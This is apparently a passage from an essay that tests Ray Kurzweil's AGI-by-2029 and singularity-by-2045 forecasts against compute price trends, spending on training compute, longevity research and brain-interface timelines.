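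Kurzweil's AGI forecast should be judged by his own definition, which covers every field at once, so superhuman results in mathematics alone don't meet it. The AGI forecast is the more important half of his 2029 prediction, since a machine that could only chat convincingly would not transform much.

### Computation per $1,000

Kurzweil's theory is about the price of computing, so the way to check it is against price trends. In the 2025 interview, he said Nvidia's latest chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. The table shows how long it would take to reach the levels in his 2005 book from there, using his own doubling time of 16 months and the two and a half years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured for graphics chips.

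| Computation for $1,000 | When the 2005 book expected it | Doublings needed from 2025 | At 16 months each | At 2.5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 per second | 2023 | 4.3 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10^17 per second | Early 2030s | 7.6 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10^26 per second | Mid-2040s | 37.5 | 2075 | 2119 |

In 2025, $1,000 bought a twentieth of the computing power Kurzweil had expected it to buy in 2023. At the growth rate he assumed, the first level is about eight years late, the second is a few years late, and the third is three decades away from its date.

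The gap seems to be closing. By Kurzweil's data, $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, so a fivefold rise in two years would be one doubling every ten months. But this is another trend based on only two points, and AI chips usually reach their headline speeds with low-precision arithmetic. If the newer figure uses lower precision than the older one, part of the gain comes from counting simpler calculations. Kurzweil's full record is more reliable. He reports a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939, which is 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months.

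The shortfall hardly matters for the 2029 prediction. At half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, hardware that matches Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, 10^16 calculations per second, costs $20,000. AI companies can afford thousands of machines at that price, so if his estimate is about right, hardware prices are not keeping AI below the level of human experts.

In the popular article *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"), Orf (2026) misstates Kurzweil's threshold for AGI. Orf writes that Kurzweil expected AGI in 2029, once technology could perform a trillion operations per second. A $1,000 computer reached roughly that speed in 2009, and this did not produce AGI.

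### How much came from spending more

Training compute grew by 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Sevilla and Roldán. At 4.5 times a year, it grows by a factor of about 3.4 million in ten years. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, computation becomes only 16 times cheaper over the same period. The remaining factor of about 210,000 has to come from something other than cheaper computation.

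Most of the growth came from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Better use of the chips, including the switch to low-precision arithmetic, also helped. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounted for less than a fifth of the growth, or about a third at Kurzweil's faster rate of 16 months.

A developer with a fixed budget would have had to wait 29 years at Kurzweil's rate, or 54 at the slower one, for a rise of 3.4 million times, which is 21.7 doublings. Developers got there in ten years by spending more. Higher spending can bring a date forward, but it can't continue for as long as prices can keep falling, because a budget that grows severalfold each year soon exceeds what any company can raise.

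### A right date for another reason

Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain, but it came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these networks, said in a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026) that such a system acquires a lot of linguistic knowledge that "wasn't put in by people".

Kapor got this wrong too, and his mistake was arguably worse. He thought a machine could not learn about human experience from text. Yet questions about human experience were among the least effective in the American experiments. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. A machine can learn to talk about such things without having felt them. We don't yet know whether it could keep this up for two hours with a judge who had read Kapor's essay.

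Kurzweil was partly right about what would drive AI progress. He told Kapor that future AI would rely on pattern recognition and self-organising methods instead of hand-written rules, which is roughly what happened. He now argues that large language models required cheap computation, which is hard to deny.

If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, how much that should raise our confidence in Kurzweil's theory depends on what rival theories predicted. Kurzweil recalls a conference around 2000 at which several hundred AI experts expected a pass to take about a hundred years. A pass in 2029 would be strong evidence against their view. It would do little to favor Kurzweil's theory over the view that AI would arrive early because companies would spend billions on it, since both would have predicted the same thing.

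If AI reaches human level in 2029 because of large budgets and a training method that Kurzweil did not foresee, his correct prediction will be a reason to take him seriously, but it won't justify extending his price curve to 2045.

### What 2045 requires

The 2005 criterion requires a year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts notes that this counts the machines produced in a year, not all those in use. The two totals are similar if computers last only a few years, so the choice between them doesn't decide whether 2045 is plausible. To reach 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2045, price-performance would have to double about every six months from 2025. Higher spending could make up a little of the difference. Kurzweil assumed $1 trillion a year, and $10 trillion would remove the need for 3.3 doublings, or four and a half years of progress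 at his rate.

His more recent criterion is a merger with AI that makes people a million times smarter. He expects AI to enter the brain in the 2030s, and told TWiT that people then won't be able to tell which thoughts are their own. According to Orf, nanorobots would reach the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. Kurzweil also expects "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes.

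| Forecast | Date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain interfaces that anyone can use | 2030s | Implants need surgery and mainly help people who can't move or communicate |
| Nanorobots that link the brain to computers | 2030s to 2045 | No public demonstration in people |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2032 | Medicine adds a few months of life expectancy a year |
| Human intelligence grows a millionfold | 2045 | Not begun, and nobody has a unit for it |

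Longevity escape velocity has the nearest deadline. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book as saying that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it by around 2030, and reports that he now predicts 2032. Researchers who share his optimism expect it later. Aubrey de Grey gives about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky considers dramatic life extension implausible this century. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced.

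The forecast is also hard to score. Life expectancy is an average for a whole population, so it can't show whether a few diligent people have reached escape velocity. Those people would have to go on living for decades before anyone could tell. A better test for 2032 is whether life expectancy in some country has begun to rise by close to a year each year, for reasons other than recovery from a war or an epidemic. This test is stricter than what Kurzweil wrote.

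He expects such rapid progress because he thinks AI will simulate biology and produce evidence about a drug "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require". That could speed up the search for drugs. But doctors would need good reason to trust a simulation over a trial, and the obvious way to get it is to compare the simulation's predictions with trial results. Trials of treatments for ageing take a long time because researchers have to follow patients as they age.

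### Too late for the machines, too early for the merger

If AI research speeds itself up as much as the AI Futures Project expects, Kurzweil's date of 2045 is far too late for a singularity in Good's sense, because his smooth price curve doesn't account for that speedup. Sentinel's date for superhuman AI, about 2028, would put the singularity 17 years earlier.

But superhuman AI would not automatically produce the merger. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), a programmer whose company makes hardware, argues that a lack of intelligence is often not what slows physical work. A chip takes three months to make, and a cargo ship from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the customer is. He underrates how much time better planning could save, since a good enough designer needs fewer attempts. Still, each attempt takes time, and in medicine it can take years.

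If superhuman AI arrived in 2028 and designed a workable brain interface almost at once, and the device needed three five-year rounds of human trials, it would be ready in 2043, two years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. A fourth round would delay it until 2048. These durations are invented, but they show how one extra round of trials could decide whether the forecast comes true, even with a superhuman designer. People would also have to want the device, and governments would have to allow it.

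By 2045, machines might have been ahead of people in every field for 15 years while the population was still almost entirely biological. Good's intelligence explosion would then have happened, but Kurzweil's singularity would not, because in his account people join the machines.
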